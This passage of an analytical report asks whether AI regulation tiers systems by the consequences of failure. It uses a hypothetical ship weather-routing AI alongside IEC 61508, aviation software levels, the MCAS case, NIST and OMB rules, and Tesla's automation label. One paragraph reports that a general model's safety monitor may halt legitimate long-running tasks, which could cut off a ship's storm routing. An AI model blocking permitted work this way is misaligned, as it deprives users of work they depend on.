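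| AI Act's systemic-risk class | Outside, because the router is not a general-purpose model | The general model may be inside; its developer has the duties |
| SB 53 | Outside, because the router is not a general model | The general model may be covered, but a bad route is not a listed danger |

These schemes wouldn't require either version to pass a test of its routes. The second may contain one of the most heavily tested models in the world, but those tests cover subjects like weapons and cyberattacks. They don't show whether the model can recognise an out-of-date storm position.

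OpenAI's five criteria for closely tracking a danger help explain the omission. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An accident caused by bad routing is plausible, measurable and immediate. But it falls short on severity, because the router would have to sink about 80 ships with crews of 25 to cause 2,000 deaths. It also fails the "net new" criterion, which requires an outcome that older tools could not produce, because ships sank in storms long before AI.

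These are good reasons for a laboratory to concentrate on pandemics and cyberattacks. OpenAI sets its threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. But it is a mistake to read "below the threshold" as "safe". Google DeepMind says a model that reaches none of its capability levels poses an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. In context, this refers only to the severe and significant risks the framework covers, but a shipping company could easily take it as a broader assurance.

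Sorting by ability also suits deliberate misuse better than accidents. A more capable model is more useful to an attacker, so the danger generally rises with ability. In ship routing, the danger often comes from a lack of ability. A better model should make fewer mistakes, but people may check it less. If a mediocre router makes a dangerous error on 1 voyage in 1,000, and masters, who distrust it, catch 95 per cent of the errors, 1 voyage in 20,000 goes ahead on a dangerous route. If a better router errs on only 1 voyage in 5,000 but masters catch just half of its errors, 1 voyage in 10,000 does. The better router then leads to twice as many voyages on dangerous routes, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

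The safeguards on a powerful general model could create a new hazard at sea. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may occasionally stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a business uses the model through its own software, the task stops if the monitor for unauthorised behaviour intervenes. If that happened to the router during a storm, the next six-hourly email might not arrive, and the master would have only an old route and forecast unless the provider had built a backup.

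## Severity of failure in safety engineering

Engineers who protect chemical plants, railways and aircraft first work out what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, then decide how reliable it has to be. Testing an AI model's abilities cannot show the consequences of a failure, such as what happens to a ship when its routing email is wrong.

Safety engineers' most general rulebook is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It covers the electronic and programmable systems that protect people from machinery and industrial processes. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway, Lundteigen (2026) describes it as the basis for separate standards on process plants, nuclear power, railways and cars.

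### How a risk graph sets a reliability target

Under IEC 61508, engineers give each protective function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. (The standard calls this a "safety function", meaning an action, whereas in the AI Act the term means a purpose.) Each level has a numerical target. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives these figures for functions that act only on demand, like an emergency valve.

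| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Less than 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | Less than 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | Less than 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A function in constant use instead has a target rate of dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 4, the target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

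A risk graph is a branching diagram for choosing the level. The analyst takes one hazardous event, assumes that the protective function does not exist, and answers four questions. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* (Torres-Echeverria, 2014) gives an example from the process industry. The last row below assumes the simplest setting of its scale.

| Factor | Question | Possible answers |
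|---|---|---|
| Consequence (C) | How many deaths would you expect if people were there? | Minor injury only; 0.01 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1; more than 1 |
| Exposure (F) | How much of the time is someone in the danger area? | Less than 10 per cent; 10 per cent or more |
| Avoidance (P) | Could people still escape or stop the accident? | Possible under set conditions; otherwise assume not |
| Demand rate (W) | How often would the event happen without the protection? | Less than once in 10 years; up to once a year; 1 to 10 times a year |

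The analyst may rate the hazard as avoidable only if something warns the operators that the protection has failed, they have a separate way to shut the process down or escape, and they have enough time to do so, usually more than an hour.

Before anyone uses the graph, the company has to decide how often it would tolerate an accident of each severity. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, then calculate the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD) for each path through the graph:

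PFD = f / (F × P × W)

Here f is the tolerable number of accidents per year, F is the share of time that people are exposed, P is the probability that they fail to avoid the accident, and W is the number of hazardous events per year.

Suppose a factory pumps solvent into a tank. A controller normally stops the pump when the tank is full, but if the controller fails, the tank overflows and the solvent can catch fire. A separate protective function closes a valve if the level gets too high. Two people sometimes work beside the tank, and a fire would have a 50 per cent chance of killing each of them, so the expected number of deaths is 1. They are there up to 10 per cent of the time, which makes F 0.1. They would have an alarm, a hand-operated valve and plenty of time, so the analyst sets P at 0.3. The controller fails up to once a year, so W is 1. The company will tolerate an accident this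 severe once in 100,000 years.

PFD = 0.00001 / (0.1 × 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.00033

The valve may therefore fail only once in 3,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

The formula does not include the purpose of the software that runs the tank, so labelling a program "optimisation" would not affect the calculation. If the factory installed an energy-saving program that made the tank overfill ten times a year, W would rise to 10 and the valve could be allowed to fail at most once in 30,000 demands. That is SIL 4, which some industries consider unrealistic to build and maintain, so the factory would probably have to change the program or the tank.

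The result depends on how many accidents the company tolerates. If it tolerated ten times as many, the valve would need only SIL 2. Torres-Echeverria warns that the graphs printed in the standards are examples, and that companies should fit them to their own limits before using them. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a graph can lead to a stricter requirement for a less severe event than for a worse one. Risk graphs also tend to give conservative results, and a single extra level can cost tens of thousands of dollars per function.

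Many oil and gas companies prefer layer of protection analysis, which estimates separately how far each existing safeguard reduces the risk. A safeguard counts only if it works independently of whatever caused the problem. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a rotor could spin too fast and break its casing. The speed controller counts as protection if a clutch fails, but not if the controller itself is the cause. By the same rule, a ship's master is a weak safeguard against a wrong storm position if his only storm chart comes from the routing software.

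### Software levels in aviation

Aircraft makers sort software by the worst failure it could contribute to. The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels, each with a number of objectives that the developer must meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 |
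| Major: reduced control, less backup or more work for the crew | C | 62 |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 |

Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives, but at level A people other than the programmers must check more of the work.

The level does not depend on how often the software is likely to fail, which is hard to estimate for any program. A potential disaster therefore does not drop to a lighter tier just because it is rare, as it could if tiers were based on expected risk. Regulators instead set probability targets for the failure of aircraft systems, such as less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

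### Three categories for ships' computers

Classification societies are private bodies that check ships against technical rules, and most merchant ships need their approval to get insurance. Their international association, IACS, has its own scheme for computers, Unified Requirement E22. The current version, IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), applies to ships ordered since 1 July 2024.

| Category | If the system fails | Examples |
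|---|---|---|
| I | No dangerous situation will follow | Fuel monitoring, security cameras, entertainment |
| II | A dangerous situation could follow eventually | Fuel treatment, alarms for the engines |
| III | A dangerous or catastrophic situation could follow immediately | Steering, propulsion control, electric power |

The danger can be to people, the ship or the environment. Makers of Category II and III systems must have a quality management system, test the product in front of the society's surveyor at the factory and again on board, and control later software changes. The society does not normally check Category I systems, though it can ask for information to confirm that they are in the right category.

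IACS requires the category to be chosen separately for each ship, and the classification society can demand a risk assessment if it has doubts. The same product can therefore be in different categories on different ships. This fits the danger better than a single label from the provider, but it means more work for the shipyard and the surveyor.

The example router would belong in Category II because getting a storm's position wrong would have no immediate effect but could endanger the ship a day or two later. However, IACS describes the typical functions of Category I as monitoring, informational and administrative, and a routing email is information. A hurried surveyor might therefore put the router, as a fuel optimiser, in Category I alongside a fuel monitor. That would misapply the categories, because failure effects define them and the examples are only guidance.

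In practice, the router would probably not get a category. E22 covers control, alarm, monitoring, safety and internal communication functions already subject to class rules. Those rules do not normally require a ship to have weather-routing software, and this router runs on a computer ashore. Building it into the ship's chart display would not bring it under E22 either. IACS excludes navigation systems required by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, because statutory rules cover them.

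The emailed router is therefore in another coverage gap. The three categories would suit it well, but, like the AI Act's failure test, they apply only to equipment that other rules have already brought into the scheme. That limit made sense when a ship's dangerous computers were the ones wired to its machinery, but it makes less sense for software that can endanger the ship by advising the master.

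Some classification societies have begun to address AI separately. Bureau Veritas' *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* introduces the French society's guidelines and lists route planning and optimisation among the current uses of machine learning at sea. Bureau Veritas says that relevant regulation is "largely lacking" and that the AI Act gives shipping only limited clarity. It also warns that biased data can lead a system to choose a worse route.

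In his March 2026 article for Cyprus Shipping News, Anil Kumar Korupoju describes how the Indian Register of Shipping approves AI systems. The society's checks range from document reviews to in-service inspections, depending on the risk. Korupoju wants developers to test their systems on real routes and in different seasons, and to record how they can fail. The society reassesses a system after a significant update and requires a way to restore an earlier version. This process is close to what a Category II system needs, and it would suit the router well if the provider applied for approval.

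The society also ties its approvals to the system's intended use, which even a scheme that sorts by consequence has to take into account.

### The rating of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A scheme based on severity works only if someone estimates the severity correctly. Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), misjudged it for a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It followed fixed rules written by engineers and was not AI. In two crashes, it applied those rules to false sensor readings. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

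According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the nose going down, counter it with the controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moved). According to the *Final Report* by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, Boeing expected the right response within three seconds.

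Because the hazard was rated "major", Boeing did not have to analyse how each part could fail or trace the combinations of faults that could lead to a disaster. KNKT found that the first analysis could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and the rating did not require it to use both.

Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the fault's other effects. On the accident flights, these included a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it nearly every time before losing control.

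During development, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful by raising the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that this was much more than the original safety assessment specified. Boeing reviewed the hazard again after a change in March 2016 and kept the same rating. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had included MCAS moving the stabiliser to its maximum limit, but KNKT found that the tests had never considered movement to the full 2.5 degrees.

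The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had the same problem and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser motor, though MCAS had activated several times before they did so. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. KNKT found that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. It also noted that the calculations left out human error, even though they often relied on the crew to stop a failure from becoming an accident.

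Boeing's misclassification of MCAS was mainly an error in applying the severity scheme. The scheme had tiers for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and the regulations required Boeing to consider what warnings the crew would get and what they would have to do. Boeing left out some of the warnings and rated the failure too low. But the scheme was also partly at fault, and a second reader could have missed the error, because the FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that crews would respond promptly without clearly explaining how to deal with several alerts at once.

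Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed by 5.5 degrees or more. Boeing also supplied the fault analysis that the original rating had not required, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

An analyst could easily make the same mistake with the example router by putting it in the lightest category because "the master will reject a bad route". That assumes the result the assessment was supposed to test. The analyst should at least test whether real masters reject bad routes, including at night and when other warnings disagree.

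### Why learned systems are hard to assess

To prove that equipment meets its target, engineers need to know how it can fail and how often. For a single valve that they test at regular intervals, the probability of failure on demand is roughly

PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. A valve with one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours) has a PFD of about 0.0044, which is good enough for SIL 2. The solvent tank needs 0.00033, so the factory would have to test the valve about every four weeks or fit a second one.

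Ordinary software does not wear out, so this formula does not work for it. IEC 61508 instead requires stricter development methods at higher levels. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, for example, it calls for systematic checks of the parts of a programming language that most often cause mistakes. These methods assume that people have a written description of what the program should do and can compare the code with it.

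A learned model has no such description. Its developers specify its behaviour indirectly, through the training data, and a reviewer cannot check millions of learned numbers like lines of code. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. She infers this from a table of desirable software properties, such as simplicity and predictable behaviour, as the standard contains no explicit ban. She also recalls that in the 1980s engineers had similar doubts about using programmable controllers for safety. They found ways to do it, and IEC 61508 was one result.

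Measuring the failure rate directly is possible but slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a router makes a dangerous error on fewer than 1 voyage in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 voyages without such an error. A fleet of 100 ships, each making 30 voyages a year, would take ten years to complete them. The provider would probably retrain the model many times before then, and each new version could behave differently. Simulated voyages are much quicker but are useful evidence only if the simulated storms are realistic.

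Learned systems also fail in ways that are hard to list in advance. A valve sticks open or shut, but a routing system can send a route that looks normal and is wrong only in an unusual kind of storm. No part has broken, so there may be no fault to detect. Korupoju warns that AI at sea usually gets worse gradually instead of stopping, which encourages crews to keep relying on it.

The car industry has gone furthest in writing standards for this problem. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compared standards against five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor performance on unfamiliar data and decisions that nobody can explain. ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for electronic faults, covered none of them. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds rules for AI.

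*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how carmakers can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 to the whole vehicle function and the parts without AI. The safety requirements for the AI still come from the hazard analysis. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should also define the range of inputs the AI must handle and add requirements when they find weaknesses in operation. Severity of failure can therefore still set the tier for a learned system, although proving that the system meets the requirements is harder.

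Work on general standards is less advanced. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report, offers information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a protective function, conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to design protective functions. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this into requirements and, according to BSI, the British standards body, will include details on machine learning. In July 2026, Lundteigen described such work as still in progress.

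Conventional protection around the AI is the easiest of these approaches to apply to the router. The provider could add a simple program, with no machine learning, that gets the latest official storm position from a separate source and blocks any route that passes within 100 miles of it. Engineers could review and test that program with existing methods, without having to prove that the learned forecast is always right. But the program would protect the ship only from dangers its developers had thought of. It would not block a route through moderate waves that happened to make the ship roll violently.

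## NIST guidance and the US federal test for high-impact AI

The United States has no federal law that sorts AI systems into tiers as the AI Act does. NIST publishes guidance that any organisation may follow, and the White House sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Both the guidance and the rules start from the harm a system could cause, much as safety engineers do, but they let the organisation that builds or uses the system judge how serious that harm is.

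### NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk by probability and severity. It sets no tiers and no limit on acceptable risk, so each organisation chooses its own limit and ranks its own risks.

Suppose the example router wastes $5,000 of fuel on 1 voyage in 10, and causes the loss of a ship and cargo worth $200 million on 1 voyage in a million. The expected cost per voyage is $500 for the wasted fuel and $200 for the lost ship and cargo, not counting harm to the crew. A company that ranks risks by expected cost would work on the fuel problem first. NIST advises treating risks of death or serious injury most urgently, which would reverse the order, but the company is free to ignore that advice.

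The framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, Map covers its study of the system's setting and possible effects, Measure covers its tests, and Manage covers its response to risks. NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories, and applying several of these to the router would reveal its possible physical consequences.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should examine | What it could learn about the router |
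|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | The purpose, users, setting and possible effects | Ships follow the routes across open ocean, including in storm seasons |
| Map 2.2 | The limits of the system's knowledge, and how people will use and oversee its output | The training records contain few storms, and a busy master may check nothing else |
| Map 3.2 | The costs of errors, including those that are not financial | An error can cost lives as well as fuel |
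| Map 5.1 | The likelihood and size of each effect, based on past uses, incident reports and other data | Ships have sunk or lost containers after using poor weather information |
| Measure 2.6 | Whether the system is safe and can fail safely | The router may send a normal-looking route based on old storm data |

Map 5.1 is probably the most useful of these because it directs the provider to the accident reports. But it refers to past uses of AI systems, and the software on El Faro was not AI. A provider that read the subcategory narrowly could omit that accident, although "other data" is broad enough to include it.

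An organisation that skips these steps breaks no rule, and NIST does not check its work. Skipping them also affects later testing, because under Measure 2.6 an organisation tests for the safety risks it found during Map. If the provider recorded only that the router saves fuel, it would probably test only how well the router predicts fuel use. The router could pass with an average error of 2 per cent even if no one had tested its routes in a storm.

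NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not require a new definition of risk or add tiers.

NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular sector or technology. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile for critical infrastructure that would cover AI in industrial control systems as well as in ordinary computing. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the planned examples include optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors". A ship-routing system built this way might warn the master that its storm data were old and switch to a more cautious route.

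The US government counts shipping as part of its critical transport infrastructure, so the profile could cover the router, unlike the EU's infrastructure entry. In April, however, NIST was still recruiting people to comment on future drafts, and the profile will be voluntary, like the framework.

### The highest-value rule in FIPS 199

An older NIST standard, FIPS 199 (2004), does set levels. Federal agencies rate an information system low if a security failure could do limited harm, moderate if it could do serious harm, and high if it could do severe or catastrophic harm, including deaths. The likelihood of a failure does not affect the rating.

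The agency rates each type of information for three kinds of loss: confidentiality (the wrong people see it), integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (people cannot get it when they need it). For each kind of loss, the agency then gives the whole system the highest rating that any of its information received.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
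|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel invoices | Low | Low | Low |
| Ships' positions and plans | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Storm data and routes | Low | High | Moderate |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the system a single level, which is the highest of the three. This makes the router a high-impact system, because false storm data could sink a ship. Averaging the nine ratings, with low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, would have given 1.4, which is closer to low than to moderate. Using the highest value stops harmless information from lowering the rating set by dangerous information. Under this rule, the invoices also need the strictest protection unless the agency moves them to another system.

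FIPS 199 is about security, so it doesn't cover every way the router can go wrong. If a hacker moves a storm on the chart, that is a loss of integrity, but it isn't one if the learned forecast puts the storm in the same wrong place, because nobody has tampered with the data. A high rating leads to tighter access controls and better backups, but not to tests of the forecast. Still, an agency that has rated the router under FIPS 199 has already worked out how bad a false route could be, and it could reuse that assessment when it classifies the AI.

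### The test for federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules for federal agencies in April 2025, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. The memo defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to jobs and public services, human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and high-value property.

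The federal test is a form of consequence-based tiering with an extra condition. The decision must matter, and it must also rest largely on the AI. The agency that uses the system applies the test, so a provider cannot determine the result by calling its product an optimiser.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include traffic control and "other systems controlling physical transit", movements of vehicles or craft that could seriously injure people, and the design of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. Agencies also have to apply the definition of high-impact to uses outside the list, whereas the EU's Annex III is exhaustive.

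An agency can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. An official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can later reverse the decision, and must give OMB the determination on request. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.

Most of these decisions depend on the words "principal basis". OMB says that AI can be part of a process in a presumed category without being a principal basis for the result, and that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memo's definition of risk also includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, but the extra duties do not apply to AI that does only this.

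In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, explained the test more fully in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calling it "functional, not formal". An AI summary of an applicant's documents is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the documents and reaches a conclusion from them, but the AI's answer is a principal basis if the official simply approves it. OPM consulted OMB but wrote only about hiring, and M-25-21, which remained in force, prevails if the two conflict.

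Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. They must test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also take feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal decisions. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

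Unlike a decision that a use is not high-impact, a waiver keeps the use in the tier but lets the agency skip one or more of the practices. The chief AI officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to renew the waiver every year, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

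### What the inventories show

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. The 2025 total was 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, built from OMB's data file, counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12 per cent. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then ruled them out, about one for every four they placed in the tier.

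The proportions vary widely between agencies. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but ruled out, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS ruled out most of the 46 because the AI only supported a decision. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had nearly 450 uses. It ruled out 13 and kept two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, which says it is unclear whether HHS has misclassified any.

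One of the 13 handles reports about the safety of children whom HHS has released from its care. HHS was receiving hundreds of these reports a day and had too few staff to review them. The software extracts facts from the reports and checks that the forms are complete. HHS ruled that the software is not high-impact because it is "narrowly focused" on those tasks and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.

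That may be right. The 2024 inventory described a similar tool that also recommended which reports to handle first, and the new entry does not mention this, so the current tool may do less. But the stated reason covers only the software's task, while the danger depends on what happens if it misses a sentence about abuse. Staff would probably notice the omission if they always read the original report, but if the backlog leads them to rely on the extracted facts, the software may have more influence than the entry suggests.

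DHS used similar reasoning for ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. It decided the tool was not high-impact because the output was "limited to normalized address data". A wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home. Whether the address is a principal basis for the visit depends on what else the officers check first.

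The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, classified a system for spotting people in distress in the water as high-impact. DHS had listed it as a pilot, but a revised inventory in July 2026 showed that it had become operational in September 2024 and had since been retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). An agency can therefore apply the tier to a system that only helps people find something, if failing to find it could lead to a death.

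The same revision moved an identity-checking app for travellers out of the high-impact tier. FedScoop reported that DHS gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. M-25-21 requires a public summary of the reasons, but OMB's published list of inventory questions has no question about this summary, which may help explain why some entries lack it.

Critics think the test is too easy to escape. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover many search tools and summaries that rarely matter. An agency could limit this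 by asking Friedler's question only where a wrong decision could kill or seriously injure someone.

The phrase "principal basis" was already in the Biden administration's rules, so it cannot by itself explain any recent fall in the share of uses under stricter rules. That share was about 16 per cent in 2024, when risks to rights and to safety had separate labels. One reason it was lower in 2025 is that NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, only one of which was high-impact. The inventory grew mostly because NASA began to report research.

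Some agencies that run dangerous equipment report no high-impact AI. The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs dams and nuclear power stations. It says none of its AI uses meets the criteria, which it describes as covering uses that "directly affect individual rights or public safety". The word "directly" is not in OMB's definition, and it could exclude a program that gives bad advice to an operator. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* also lists none, although the department runs large dams. Both reports may be correct, since the two agencies may use AI only for harmless tasks.

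The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for the 2022 financial year and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some left out required details, and two listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations in response. Its findings are a reason to treat the totals with caution, but they cannot show whether agencies now choose the right tier, because the high-impact tier did not exist until 2025.

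Missing answers are also weaker evidence than they appear. AI Analytics found that agencies left the safeguard questions blank for roughly 71 per cent of high-impact uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed uses. Many of the 445 may still have been in development or on trial.

### The example router

M-25-21 does not apply to private container lines, so suppose a federal research agency buys the router for its own ships. The agency first checks the categories of AI that are presumed to be high-impact. There is a good case that the router falls into one, because it affects the movement of a craft at sea and a bad route could injure the crew. The agency could object that the router only sends an email and controls nothing. Even if that were correct, the agency would still have to apply the general definition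 of high-impact AI.

The choice of course has a significant effect on human safety, and the ship is also high-value property. The remaining question is whether the route is a principal basis for the master's decision. OMB writes "a" principal basis, so there can be more than one. The router may therefore still meet the test if the master gives equal weight to an official forecast.

The agency could look for evidence in the ships' records. Suppose masters accepted 90 of the last 100 routes unchanged. That alone would prove little, because most of the routes were probably good. If the masters had checked an official forecast before accepting 80 of the 90, the router may only have informed their decisions. If they had checked one for only 10, the router was the main reason for most of their courses. By OPM's reasoning, a master's formal approval would not change that. The master of APL England,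 who came to rely on routing software more than on other weather sources, would be a strong example of software output serving as the principal basis for decisions.

The same router could therefore be high-impact on one ship and not on another. OMB's test tracks the danger more closely than the EU's, which relies on the type of product, but it requires the agency to know how its crews work. An agency that did not check could write that the router "supports the master, who makes the final decision" and classify it as not high-impact. The statement would be true, but it would not settle whether the router's output is a principal basis for the master's decision, which is the criterion in OMB's test.

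The agency might also mistake the router for ordinary navigation software. OMB lets agencies report common commercial uses together, and its list of these uses includes "planning travel routes using AI-driven map applications". That example seems meant for staff travelling to meetings. OMB requires a separate entry for any high-impact use, so the agency would have to decide whether the router is high-impact before grouping it with common uses.

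If the router is high-impact, the agency must test it before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, which should include storms. Where practicable, it must also add a fail-safe, such as an alarm when the storm data are more than six hours old. The impact assessment suits ships less well, because OMB names privacy, civil rights and civil liberties among the effects that the agency must document but does not mention physical injury there. An agency that followed the headings literally could complete the assessment without considering the risk of the ship sinking.

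## Driver assistance, wellness devices and companion chatbots

A federal agency that classifies its own AI can find out how its staff use it, but a company that sells to the public describes its product once, and millions of customers then decide how far to rely on it. Tesla, the wearables company WHOOP and Character.AI have each been in a dispute with a regulator or with bereaved families over a product whose description limited the company's legal duties.

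### Tesla's Level 2 label

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the usual scale of driving automation in a standard called J3016.

| Level | Who drives | Who deals with trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The person, with at most some help with steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person, without waiting for a request |
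| 3 | The system, in set conditions | The person, on request |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, anywhere a person could drive | The system |

SAE International's *J3016* (2018) assigns a level of driving automation according to how the maker designed the system. A driver's role is the one the design expects of them, so someone who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver. This is sensible, because otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver picked up a phone. But it also means that the level stays the same even when there is evidence that drivers routinely look away.

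In 2016, the US government let manufacturers choose the automation level of their vehicles. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, would review each choice and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

Tesla classes Autopilot and its more ambitious Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2. Its product page, quoted in CalBike's *A bike-first standard for “self-driving” claims*, stated that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

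California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, so that label determines whether they apply. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened the rules in April 2026, as it explains in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| | Level 2 car | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| State permits | None | For testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and commercial use |
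| Test miles required | None | 50,000 in each testing phase |
| Safety case | None | A structured case covering hardware, software and operations |
| Traffic violations | Police cite the driver | Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer |
| Regular data for the DMV | None | Collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles travelled |

A manufacturer with a permit also needs the DMV's approval to change the level of automation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state probably learns least from the required test miles and more from the safety case and continuing reports. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so 100,000 miles of testing cannot show whether an automated car is less likely than a human driver to kill someone.

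Critics have argued since 2021 that Tesla chose the wrong level. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, wrote that the FSD beta, which selected customers were then trying on public roads, had the abilities of a Level 3 or 4 system, and that Tesla's own classification kept it out of state supervision. The law professor Smith (2021) also argued from California's statute that a driver's presence can't be enough to make a car non-autonomous, because the state regulates the testing of autonomous vehicles with a human driver on board.

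The disagreement is about why the driver is there. If Tesla designed FSD as a system that a person supervises, Level 2 is correct. If it is developing a driverless car and using its customers as safety drivers, Level 2 is an application error, or strategic labelling if Tesla chose it to avoid the permits. The system still needs supervision, which supports the first reading, but Tesla's ambition to run driverless taxis supports the second. J3016 cannot settle this because the design intent is in dispute and Tesla holds most of the evidence about it.

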